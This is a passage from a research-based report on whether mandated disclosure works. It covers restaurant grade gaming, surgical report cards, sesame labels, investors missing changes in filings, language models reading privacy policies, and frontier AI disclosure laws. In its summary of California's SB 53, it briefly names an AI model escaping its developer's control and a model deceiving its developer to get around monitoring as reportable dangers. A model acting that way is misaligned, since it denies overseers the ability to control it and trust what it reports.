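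Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the study came out, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the local debates the paper identified.

### San Diego and New York

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, analysed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that grades often gave customers very little information. San Diego County has graded restaurants since 1947 and gives an A for 90 points or more. In November 2011, eight of its 8,941 graded restaurants had a B and none had a C. Inspectors had scored 703 restaurants at exactly 90 and only two at 89.

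Some of the 703 may have cleaned up just enough to earn an A. But inspectors can also choose, for example, whether to deduct two points or four for a dirty surface. One San Diego inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but added, "I usually warn somebody at that point." A restaurant that missed an A could also pay for another inspection, and nearly a quarter of those that scored below 90 had an A within a day.

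San Diego's inspection scores were more informative than the letter grades based on them. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of scoring at least 95 at the next inspection, compared with 47% for one that had scored lower. Publishing the scores would have given customers information that the letter grades left out.

New York City's grades were more varied but much less consistent. The city introduced them in July 2010, giving an A for fewer than 14 violation points. Before then, 1,424 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended with 13 and 1,416 with 14. A restaurant's score at one initial inspection explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the next, compared with about a quarter in San Diego. Restaurants that scored in the A range at one initial inspection had only a 37% chance of doing so at the next.

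Ho suspects that New York's scoring sheet asked inspectors for too much detail. A restaurant received six penalty points for thirty fresh mouse droppings in one area and seven for thirty-one. The city also let restaurants post a "grade pending" sign while they contested a result, which meant few displayed a B or C for long. Resolving these disputes took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

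Ho found no sign that New York's restaurant grades made people healthier. Complaints to the city about food poisoning did not fall, and online searches for "food poisoning" changed in the same way as in nearby areas without grades. Both measures are crude, and grades might encourage customers to complain.

Los Angeles has a similar cluster of scores at 90. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, points out that a letter grade creates a stronger incentive to manipulate scores near a threshold than publishing the number would. In 2017 the county tried to address this by adding a three-point penalty when an inspector recorded more than one four-point violation. For some violations, inspectors can deduct either two or four points, depending on severity. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46%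 more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the new penalty could affect the grade.

The inspectors who did this tended to be stricter than their colleagues when no grade was at stake, so removing them could make the scores less reliable. Makofske's evidence comes from long after 1998, so it cannot show how much of the original improvement came from leniency, but it confirms that the risk Jin and Leslie tried to rule out was real.

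### What happened to the hospital finding

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader began re-examining the Los Angeles result while designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County. They had assumed that the 20% reduction was correct, but found that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much by chance that their trial might not detect even an effect of that size. To find out why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they expanded the hospital data, which had covered 1995–1999, to cover 1983–2009. They also collected reports of laboratory-confirmed illness, which go back to 1964 for salmonella.

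The longer records showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit Southern California in the years before the grades, and its main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after the peak, so the end of the outbreak appeared in their data as a fall in illness. Northern California had not had the outbreak, so Los Angeles seemed to improve much more than the rest of the state.

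Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella cases fell just as far.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found about the same apparent effect there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

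The original formula also had a flaw. It used admissions for other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because restaurant hygiene should not affect them. But it assumed that these admissions followed the same trend as food-related admissions outside Los Angeles, where food-related admissions were falling and other digestive admissions were rising.

Figures from the rest of Southern California show how this creates a false effect. On the logarithmic scale that both studies use, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 (about 17%) both there and in Los Angeles. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 or 0.09 in both areas, so the true difference is close to zero. The original formula replaces the comparison area's two trends with their average, a fall of 0.05. Compared with that average, Los Angeles appears to do about 0.15 better on food-related illness and 0.14 worse on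 other digestive illness. The formula adds these gaps, which produces an apparent reduction of about a quarter.

With the formula corrected, the estimates still show a fall of about 14% to 18% when they use the original years and the rest of California as the comparison. The effect disappears when the comparison is the rest of Southern California. It also shrinks to about 10%, which could easily be chance, when the count includes campylobacter, a leading cause of food poisoning that the original study left out.

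Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stood by their finding that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They agreed that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades' benefits might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, report that Jin and Leslie also accepted that results from the corrected formula were more trustworthy.

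Handan-Nader and Ho give good reasons to doubt that the benefits spread. San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles, and illness had been falling across the region since the outbreak peaked. If the grades had caused the decline, Los Angeles should have improved first and most, since its inspectors needed months to issue cards to more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead, the neighbouring counties improved by the same amount at the same time, which the outbreak explains much better than the grades do.

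The Seattle and King County trial, which introduced grading at randomly assigned times, also found no health benefit. It had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in reported illness. A smaller benefit remains possible there and in Los Angeles. In an earlier version of their article, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that sound methods could miss even substantial effects in the hospital data.

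There is no longer good evidence that the Los Angeles grades kept people out of hospital. Ho and colleagues did not test the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding still suggests that customers cared about the grades, but without the hospital finding, there is no independent evidence that the rise in scores reflected cleaner kitchens.

### Voluntary grades in Maricopa County

Since 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, have been able to choose whether to have a letter grade posted, though their full inspection reports are online either way. Jin reports in The Regulatory Review that 57.6% of inspections led to an online grade, and that the share declined slightly over time.

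Of the restaurants that did not disclose their grade, 48% had earned an A, so a diner who assumed the worst about a missing grade would have been wrong nearly half the time. This does not fit the unravelling argument, under which nearly every restaurant except the worst would disclose. *Incomplete Disclosure* suggests that many of the best restaurants felt no need to advertise their grade, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants used theirs to stand out.

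A mandate clearly makes grades more complete, but whether it makes kitchens cleaner is less clear. Jin notes that violations fell only slightly in Maricopa while scores shifted dramatically in Los Angeles, but also that two places at different times are hard to compare. Within Los Angeles, the gain from compulsory cards was only about one point larger than the gain from voluntary ones. That comparison is also imperfect, because restaurants with voluntary cards may have expected cards to become compulsory soon.

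### Death rates for heart surgery

Surgeons and dialysis centres, unlike restaurants, can improve their grades by turning away difficult cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery. The figures were adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon may notice risks that the adjustment misses.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this selection in national records of elderly Medicare patients. They measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before treatment, which the report cards could not have influenced. They compared bypass patients with all heart attack patients, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. In the two states with report cards, bypass patients became healthier relative to all heart attack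 patients after the cards appeared, compared with the trend in other states.

The same comparison showed that treatment became more expensive and health outcomes became worse across all heart attack patients, especially for the sickest. Report cards also helped match severely ill patients with suitable hospitals, but this benefit did not make up for the harm. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

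Later studies were more positive about surgeons' work. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) found that New York hospitals with a high published death rate lost some of their healthier patients and then improved. Kolstad (2013) found that Pennsylvania surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as to the prospect of losing business. These studies measured quality by adjusted death rates, so hidden selection could bias their results more than those of a study of everyone who had a heart attack. But they make it likely that some surgeons improved. Selection and improvement can happen together, and a lower published death rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

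### Sesame in American bread

A company can also defeat the purpose of a disclosure law while telling the truth. From January 2023, American food makers had to declare sesame as a major allergen. Safety rules also required them to keep undeclared sesame out of their products, which is difficult in a bakery that makes seeded and plain buns on the same equipment. Some companies found it easier to add a little sesame flour to bread that had contained none and list it as an ingredient. The Associated Press reported in December 2022 that families of people with sesame allergies were losing foods they had relied on.

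Those labels were accurate, prominent and easy to understand, so they would have passed most tests of a good disclosure. The law helped people avoid sesame that manufacturers had previously listed under words such as "spices", but it also made some products unsafe for the people it was supposed to protect. The Food and Drug Administration discouraged manufacturers from adding sesame but said it was legal. In 2024 it warned Bimbo Bakeries about labels that listed sesame or nuts that were not in the recipe. A company therefore could not declare sesame just as a precaution, but it could add a small amount and then declare it.

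The law rewarded accurate disclosure, and the companies provided it in the cheapest way. A rule that also banned adding an allergen just to avoid cleaning would have closed this loophole, but it would have gone beyond disclosure.

### Does gaming show that disclosure works?

Jin argues that companies would not bother to game a disclosure that had no effect on them, which is a good reply to the claim that published grades have no influence. The Los Angeles revenue figures support this argument, as does Dai and Luca's San Francisco study, *Digitizing Disclosure*. When the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores, signs of users' intent to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%.

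A stronger incentive to earn a good grade helps only if improving costs less than gaming, or if regulators make gaming harder. For example, an A might be worth $15,000 a year to a restaurant. If cleaning the kitchen properly costs $10,000 and persuading the inspector to overlook a violation costs $2,000 in time and trouble, the owner will do better by persuading the inspector. Doubling the value of the A doesn't change which option is cheaper, and it may lead owners who previously thought neither was worthwhile to start persuading inspectors too.

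Jin proposes studying how companies manipulate a measure and then improving it, as American regulators did with rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles. This is sensible for restaurants, where a misleading grade may do little harm while officials fix the measure. The case for it is weaker with surgical report cards, because patients whom surgeons turn away are harmed in the meantime. Repairs can also fail, as in Los Angeles, where inspectors adapted to the new penalty after the 2017 change.

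### Signs of improvement and of gaming

The best way to tell improvement from gaming is to look at an outcome that neither the discloser nor the grader records. The outcome must also be common enough to measure. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in 1995–1999, but 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases, so the laboratory reports were a better test of the grades. Researchers also need several years of data from before the policy, and should apply their method to places that did not adopt it. If they find an "effect" there too, something other than the policy may have caused the change.

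A cluster of results that barely meet a threshold is suspicious, particularly if it appears only after the threshold starts to matter, as in New York. It does not prove manipulation, because a restaurant may honestly clean up just enough to pass. Comparing types of violation can help separate the two explanations. If kitchens have become cleaner, violations with a fixed penalty should fall along with those that inspectors can mark up or down. If only the severe version of a discretionary violation becomes rarer, the drop probably reflects a change in how inspectors score more than a change in kitchen hygiene.

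Audits can test the grader by sending a second inspector, who has not seen the first score, to the same restaurant unannounced. A large gap between the two results would show that the grade depends heavily on who awards it. In Santa Clara County, California, one inspector recorded 442 major violations while another recorded none. The timing of visits also matters, because a real improvement should last until the next surprise inspection. In New York, scores clustered just inside the A range much more sharply at reinspections, which usually came within a month, than at the less predictable initial visits.

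When disclosers can choose whom they serve or what they sell, any test of whether disclosure worked has to include people who have dropped out of the figures. For surgery, that means following everyone with the disease, including patients who never had an operation, and for allergen labels, counting the products a person with the allergy can still safely eat.

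## Expert and machine readers of corporate disclosures

Restaurant and hospital grades are simple because most people who use them can't judge the evidence behind them. The alternative is to publish the full details and rely on experts to read them. Companies that sell shares to the American public do this in reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider exempt filings meant for experts from their critique. If disclosure needs only a few skilled readers, it should work well for SEC filings, because investors can make money by noticing something in them before others do.

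### Who reads an annual report

Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, counted requests for annual reports on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, from 2003 to 2012. Immediately after a listed company filed its report, investors requested it only 28.4 times in total, on average.

EDGAR's logs don't record people who read the report elsewhere. Li and Sun list Bloomberg, Yahoo Finance and companies' own websites as other sources in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*. But financial data services often condense the accounts into standard categories, so their users may see the figures without the text around them.

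Having few readers matters less for corporate filings than for software licences. People who read licences protect other buyers only if enough of them decline to buy, whereas one large fund that reads a filing and trades on it can move the share price for everyone. A better test than the number of readers is whether share prices respond to filings.

Investors respond to annual reports, though slowly. *Financial reporting complexity and investor underreaction to 10-K information* (You and Zhang, 2008) found unusual trading and price movements in the days around annual report filings. Companies whose shares rose then tended to be more profitable later, so investors were responding to real information. But prices kept drifting for 12 months, which suggests that investors took in only part of it at first.

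Analysts use filings too. According to *Factors associated with price reactions and analysts' forecast revisions around SEC filings*, they revised their earnings forecasts around filing dates both before and after EDGAR put the documents online. Before EDGAR, they seem to have been less willing to search every filing for warning signs such as a large gap between reported profit and cash, so the effort of reading affected professionals as well as consumers.

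### Changes in wording that investors missed

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) tested whether investors notice when a company rewrites its report, using the annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed from 1995 to 2014. Annual reports became about six times as long over that period, and averaged 44,430 words. The number of changes from one year to the next rose more than twelvefold.

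Cohen and colleagues compared each report with the one from a year earlier, using simple measures of shared wording that don't require software to understand the text. One measure divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect weakness in sales" share two of eight different words, so they score 0.25. If the company only adds "worldwide" to the first sentence, the old and new versions score 0.83.

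Each month, the researchers sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed, then calculated the return from buying shares in the group that changed least and betting against the group that changed most. After adjustment for standard risk factors, the return was 0.34% to 0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year. It rose to 1.88% a month when they looked only at changes to the section on business risks, though the plausible range is wide, at roughly 0.5% to 3.2%.

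Most of the changes were bad news, and 86% were negative in tone. On average, share prices did not react when the rewritten reports came out, but fell over the following months as the bad news appeared in earnings or newspapers. Analysts missed the warnings too, and the companies that had rewritten their reports went on to earn less than forecast.

The medical products company Baxter is one example. Its report of 23 February 2010 mentioned its Colleague infusion pump almost three times as often as the previous year's report. It also warned of possible "substantial additional charges" for the pump, where the earlier warning had said "additional charges". The share price hardly moved. Two months later, The New York Times reported a regulatory clampdown on such pumps and then a large recall of Baxter's. The shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

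The average across all listed companies is stronger evidence than an example picked with hindsight. Extra risk probably doesn't explain the lower returns of companies that rewrote their reports, because investors usually demand higher returns from riskier companies. Download records also suggest inattention. When more of a report's readers had also downloaded the previous year's report, the share price moved more at the time of filing and less afterwards.

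These results are compatible with the evidence that prices respond to filings. Financial tables usually print last year's figures beside this year's, so investors can see at once what has changed. To compare the text, they must find the old report. Cohen and colleagues found that investors coped better when the text included comparisons, with phrases such as "compared to last year". Still, for two decades professional investors missed warnings that a simple word count could find. The data end in 2014, and funds that compare texts automatically have probably captured some of the profit since then.

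### Companies that write for software

Software now downloads far more filings than people do. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Many of these downloads were probably bulk copies that nobody analysed.

Companies have adapted their writing to machine readers. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and avoided language that software would score as negative. Until a list of words that count as negative in finance was published in 2011, companies could not easily know which words would lower their scores. Negative wording fell after the list came out, which supports the idea that companies were writing for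 the software. The release of the language model BERT in 2018 provided a second test of this idea.

Cao and colleagues warn that writing for machines could lead to manipulation and even collusion. Programs that count words are especially easy to fool, because a company can delete a negative word without fixing the problem it described. But Arbel and Becher (2022), in *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, point out that companies could also deliberately mislead more capable AI readers, and that the law is poorly equipped to detect this.

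### Language models as readers of consumer terms

Language models can read all the software licences that hardly any shoppers open. In *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher used models to simplify standard contracts and privacy policies. The new versions were 66.9% shorter, took almost 15 minutes less to read and were suitable for a fifth-grade reader, while keeping most of the essential information.

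In *Decoding the Legalese*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to convert 10,000 website privacy policies into structured data. The model extracted about 100 statements per policy on what data the company collects and what it does with the data. The researchers checked a sample of 506 statements and judged 500 valid.

More detailed labels were harder to assign. The model and a human checker agreed only 52% of the time on why a company shares data. But when a second person judged such disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model, the human's answers did not do significantly better than the model's on any type of label. Part of the difficulty comes from the policies, because 56.5% of the statements that applied to particular kinds of data did not make clear which data they covered.

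The check tested whether the extracted statements were correct, but not how many the model had missed. OpenAI's content filter caused some omissions by blocking part of the analysis for 699 websites.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with older specialised programs on the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok and WhatsApp. Three of the results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds.

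| Task | Older program | Best language model result |
|---|---|---|
| Check for the basic information that EU data protection law requires (F1) | 48% | 94% |
| Make a more detailed check, including the legal grounds for using data (F1) | 69% | 90% |
| Count the types of data, recipients and purposes across the ten policies (F1) | 67% | 88% |
| Find contradictions within a policy (share of flagged cases that were real) | 0% | 26% |

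The models were good at detecting whether a policy contained something but poor at judging whether two statements conflicted. Only 18 of the 120 contradictions they flagged were real. In one false alarm, a model flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company as its European provider but an American one as the contact for privacy questions. Of the 18 real contradictions, 15 turned up under only one of the four combinations of model and instructions, so any single run missed most of them. Both models were among the best available in January 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

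The high rate of false alarms is a reason to be careful with the figures in *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026), which looked for privacy policies that contradict their own promises. For example, a company might promise not to sell personal information and later describe giving it to advertising partners. A panel of three models confirmed at least one such contradiction in 15 of 123 policies collected in 2026, but no human expert has checked the panel's verdicts.

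A missed clause can do more harm than a false alarm, because the user has no reason to look again. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models wrongly reported that a commercial contract had no relevant clause. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% for GPT-4.1, but more than 30% for one small open model. People also make mistakes. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), researchers and a model agreed more than 80% of the time on three of four questions about online shops' policies, and some disagreements were the researchers' errors.

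### What cheap reading leaves unsolved

Summaries still take time to read. McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading privacy policies would take a person 244 hours a year. If language models cut that by 66.9%, about 81 hours would remain. An assistant that alerted people only to problems would save much more time if most of its alerts were right. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 flagged about two contradictions per policy, and roughly three-quarters of them were false. At that rate, someone who visited 1,462 websites a year would receive about 2,800 alerts, or nearly eight a day. The real number would be lower, since popular apps have longer policies than most websites. Even so, people would probably learn to ignore the alerts, as they do with repeated security warnings.

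It makes more sense for one organisation to read each policy on everyone's behalf. Aryal and colleagues spent about $350 on all their tests of the ten policies, including many repeated runs, so a single reading would cost far less. Software can also track changes over time. Tang and colleagues scored TikTok's policies from 2024 and 2026 and found that the newer one did worse on transparency and user protection, mainly because TikTok had removed a statement limiting other companies in its group to remote access "as needed". Investors overlooked such changes in company filings, but software can now look for them in thousands of policies.

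Even a careful reader can't tell from a policy whether the company follows it. That requires observing what the company's products do. Brackin cites a study in which up to 42.4% of apps behaved inconsistently with their policies. In the system that Tang and colleagues designed, a company could raise its score by rewriting its policy without changing how it handles data.

Machine reading could, in principle, revive the informed minority by warning enough buyers about a bad term, but those buyers also need an alternative. They will rarely switch if every seller uses the same clause, or if all their friends are on one social network.

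Some people will not act on a disclosure even when they can. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), people choosing apps in a virtual reality store could consult a language-model assistant. The assistant helped them decide but was not the main factor. The evidence is self-reported and covers only productivity apps. The assistant also sent participants' questions to an outside service, which created a new privacy risk.

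### How a false promise becomes enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's violation of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It must show that the company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, but not that any particular customer relied on the claim or that the company meant to deceive. The published policy is the claim, so the FTC mainly needs evidence that the company did not follow it.

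The FTC's case against the dating app OkCupid rested on this rule. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, OkCupid's policy limited sharing to recipients such as service providers and business partners, and promised users a chance to opt out. McDermott's *FTC swipes right on consumer protection* (2026) explains that the FTC alleges OkCupid gave users' photos, locations and demographic details in 2014 to an unrelated company in which its founders had invested. GRC Report's *FTC Takes Aim at Match & OkCupid Over Alleged Data Sharing* puts the number of photos at nearly three million.

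The settlement came on 30 March 2026, twelve years after the alleged sharing. The FTC said it bans OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy policies. But it requires neither a compliance programme nor notice to users, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). The FTC also alleged that the companies had publicly denied the sharing and obstructed its investigation. An expert could not have discovered the breach from the policy alone, and even the FTC needed a court to enforce its requests for information.

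Some FTC orders provide for continuing checks. A 2022 order requires X, formerly Twitter, to report regularly to the agency on its handling of user data. Budington (2026) reports in *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that X asked the FTC in May 2026 to cancel or change the order. Budington was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the request.

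In July 2026, the FTC and authorities in California and Utah brought a similar case against the telehealth company Hims & Hers. They allege that the company shared health information with advertising platforms despite saying it would stay private (Gardner Law, *FTC Targets Health Data Sharing and Privacy Claims*). Five more states joined the case in November (FTC, 2026). The company calls the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*), and they remain unproven.

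This kind of enforcement encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* advises companies to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they are certain the statement is true and will stay true. It is harder to prove that a company broke a vague policy. Deception law therefore works better alongside a mandate that specifies what companies must disclose, so that they can't protect themselves by saying little.

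### What an intermediary needs

The experience with filings and privacy policies suggests that an intermediary needs five things.

| Condition | Company filings | Privacy policies |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Analysts and fund managers | Lawyers and researchers, increasingly with software |
| Funding | Trading profits and fees from investors | Donations, research grants or public budgets |
| Comparable data | Good for figures, poor for text | Poor, since companies use different formats and vague terms |
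| Means of checking | Audits, and later earnings | Tests of apps, or legal power to demand records |
| Someone able to act | Investors, who can sell their shares | Mainly regulators, since customers often lack alternatives |

Funding is perhaps the largest difference. An investor who spots a warning in a filing can profit by trading before others notice it. Someone who finds a bad clause in a privacy policy has no comparable way to profit, and once the finding is public, anyone can use it for free. Watchdogs therefore usually depend on donors or governments. They could charge the companies they review, but would then have a reason to be lenient.

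Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Investors had the expertise, the money and the power to act, but they missed changes in wording that were tedious to find. The FTC had OkCupid's policy and the authority to enforce it, but had to go to court to get information. Cheap machine reading helps most with expertise and comparison and much less with the other three conditions.

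A disclosure law can prescribe a common format and require companies to mark changes since the last version. It can also give outside reviewers access to the underlying records and make an agency responsible for acting on what they find. The watchdogs and evaluators who examine AI developers depend on the same conditions.

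## What frontier AI disclosure laws require and whom they address

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report on those models' risks. The European Union has a code of practice with a similar aim. Few chatbot users would finish reading one of these documents, which is a problem only if the laws depend on users to read them. The texts are good evidence of what lawmakers intended, because they specify who receives each document, what the developer may leave out and who can act if something is wrong.

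### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover harms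 that users are much more likely to encounter, such as wrong answers or leaks of personal data.

Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, an account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

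A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may include this information in a longer document, often called a system card or model card.

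A company must publish a report when it makes a model available to outsiders, but not if it uses the model only internally. If a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk of internal use, it sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model doesn't count unless it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and materially increases catastrophic risk.

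Much of the information stays out of public view. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of incidents.

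The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation or a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The rules do not cover reports to journalists or watchdog groups.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

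SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, whereas mandated disclosure alone leaves the discloser free to carry on as before. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't comply. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar power over broken privacy promises, but SB 53 requires the company to make promises, and the attorney general need not show that a breach would mislead anyone. The state doesn't decide what the promises are, however, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. The risk of a penalty gives developers a reason to promise less, as it does for companies whose lawyers advise them to avoid "we never" in privacy policies.

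### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects a developer's framework must cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers release the same models nationwide. Only California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

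The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally differed more from California's law than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

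New York still gives its officials more resources and authority than California does. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. A dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers will fund it. The office can write detailed rules and consider requiring further publications. It must also agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer can set its own reasonable schedule. However, the New York act has no whistleblower section.

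Illinois made the largest addition. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois is the first of the three to require outside checks. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

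The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's disclosure rules, including the duty to follow its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer that set lax thresholds for danger and kept to them could pass.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has some reason to be lenient. Illinois limits this by banning financial ties between the two and any payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the act doesn't entitle them to the full report.

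Illinois requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This suggests that lawmakers didn't expect ordinary customers to read the summaries, since they would more likely have asked for plain language if they had.

### The EU code of practice

The EU relies even less on public readers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign the code must keep documentation on each model. According to the European Commission (2025), they give the relevant parts to companies that build products on the model, and provide the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The code only recommends making the documentation public, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's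 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Makers of the most advanced models must also give the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Both deadlines are shorter than California's 15 days, but the five-day deadline is longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. The deadline for a breach applies whether or not anyone has died or been hurt, unlike the one in SB 53.

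Under the timetable set in 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 for new models. They begin in 2027 for models already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled. None of the three American acts lets officials test a model or withdraw it because it is dangerous.

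### A law for consumers

California has a second AI disclosure law, AB 2013, that is much closer to a food label. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must indicate, for example, where the data came from, whether they include personal information or copyrighted works, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. In its history of the law, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a legislative committee argued Californians couldn't make informed purchasing decisions without knowing what data had gone into AI products, an argument that relies on the reader route.

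Opponents complained that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets, so legislators made the required disclosures less specific. They replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give a general range instead of the number of data points. Shen and colleagues find three gaps between what such laws are supposed to do and what they do.

The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a company trained its model on a particular book, but AB 2013 requires the company to disclose only whether its training data include any copyrighted material.

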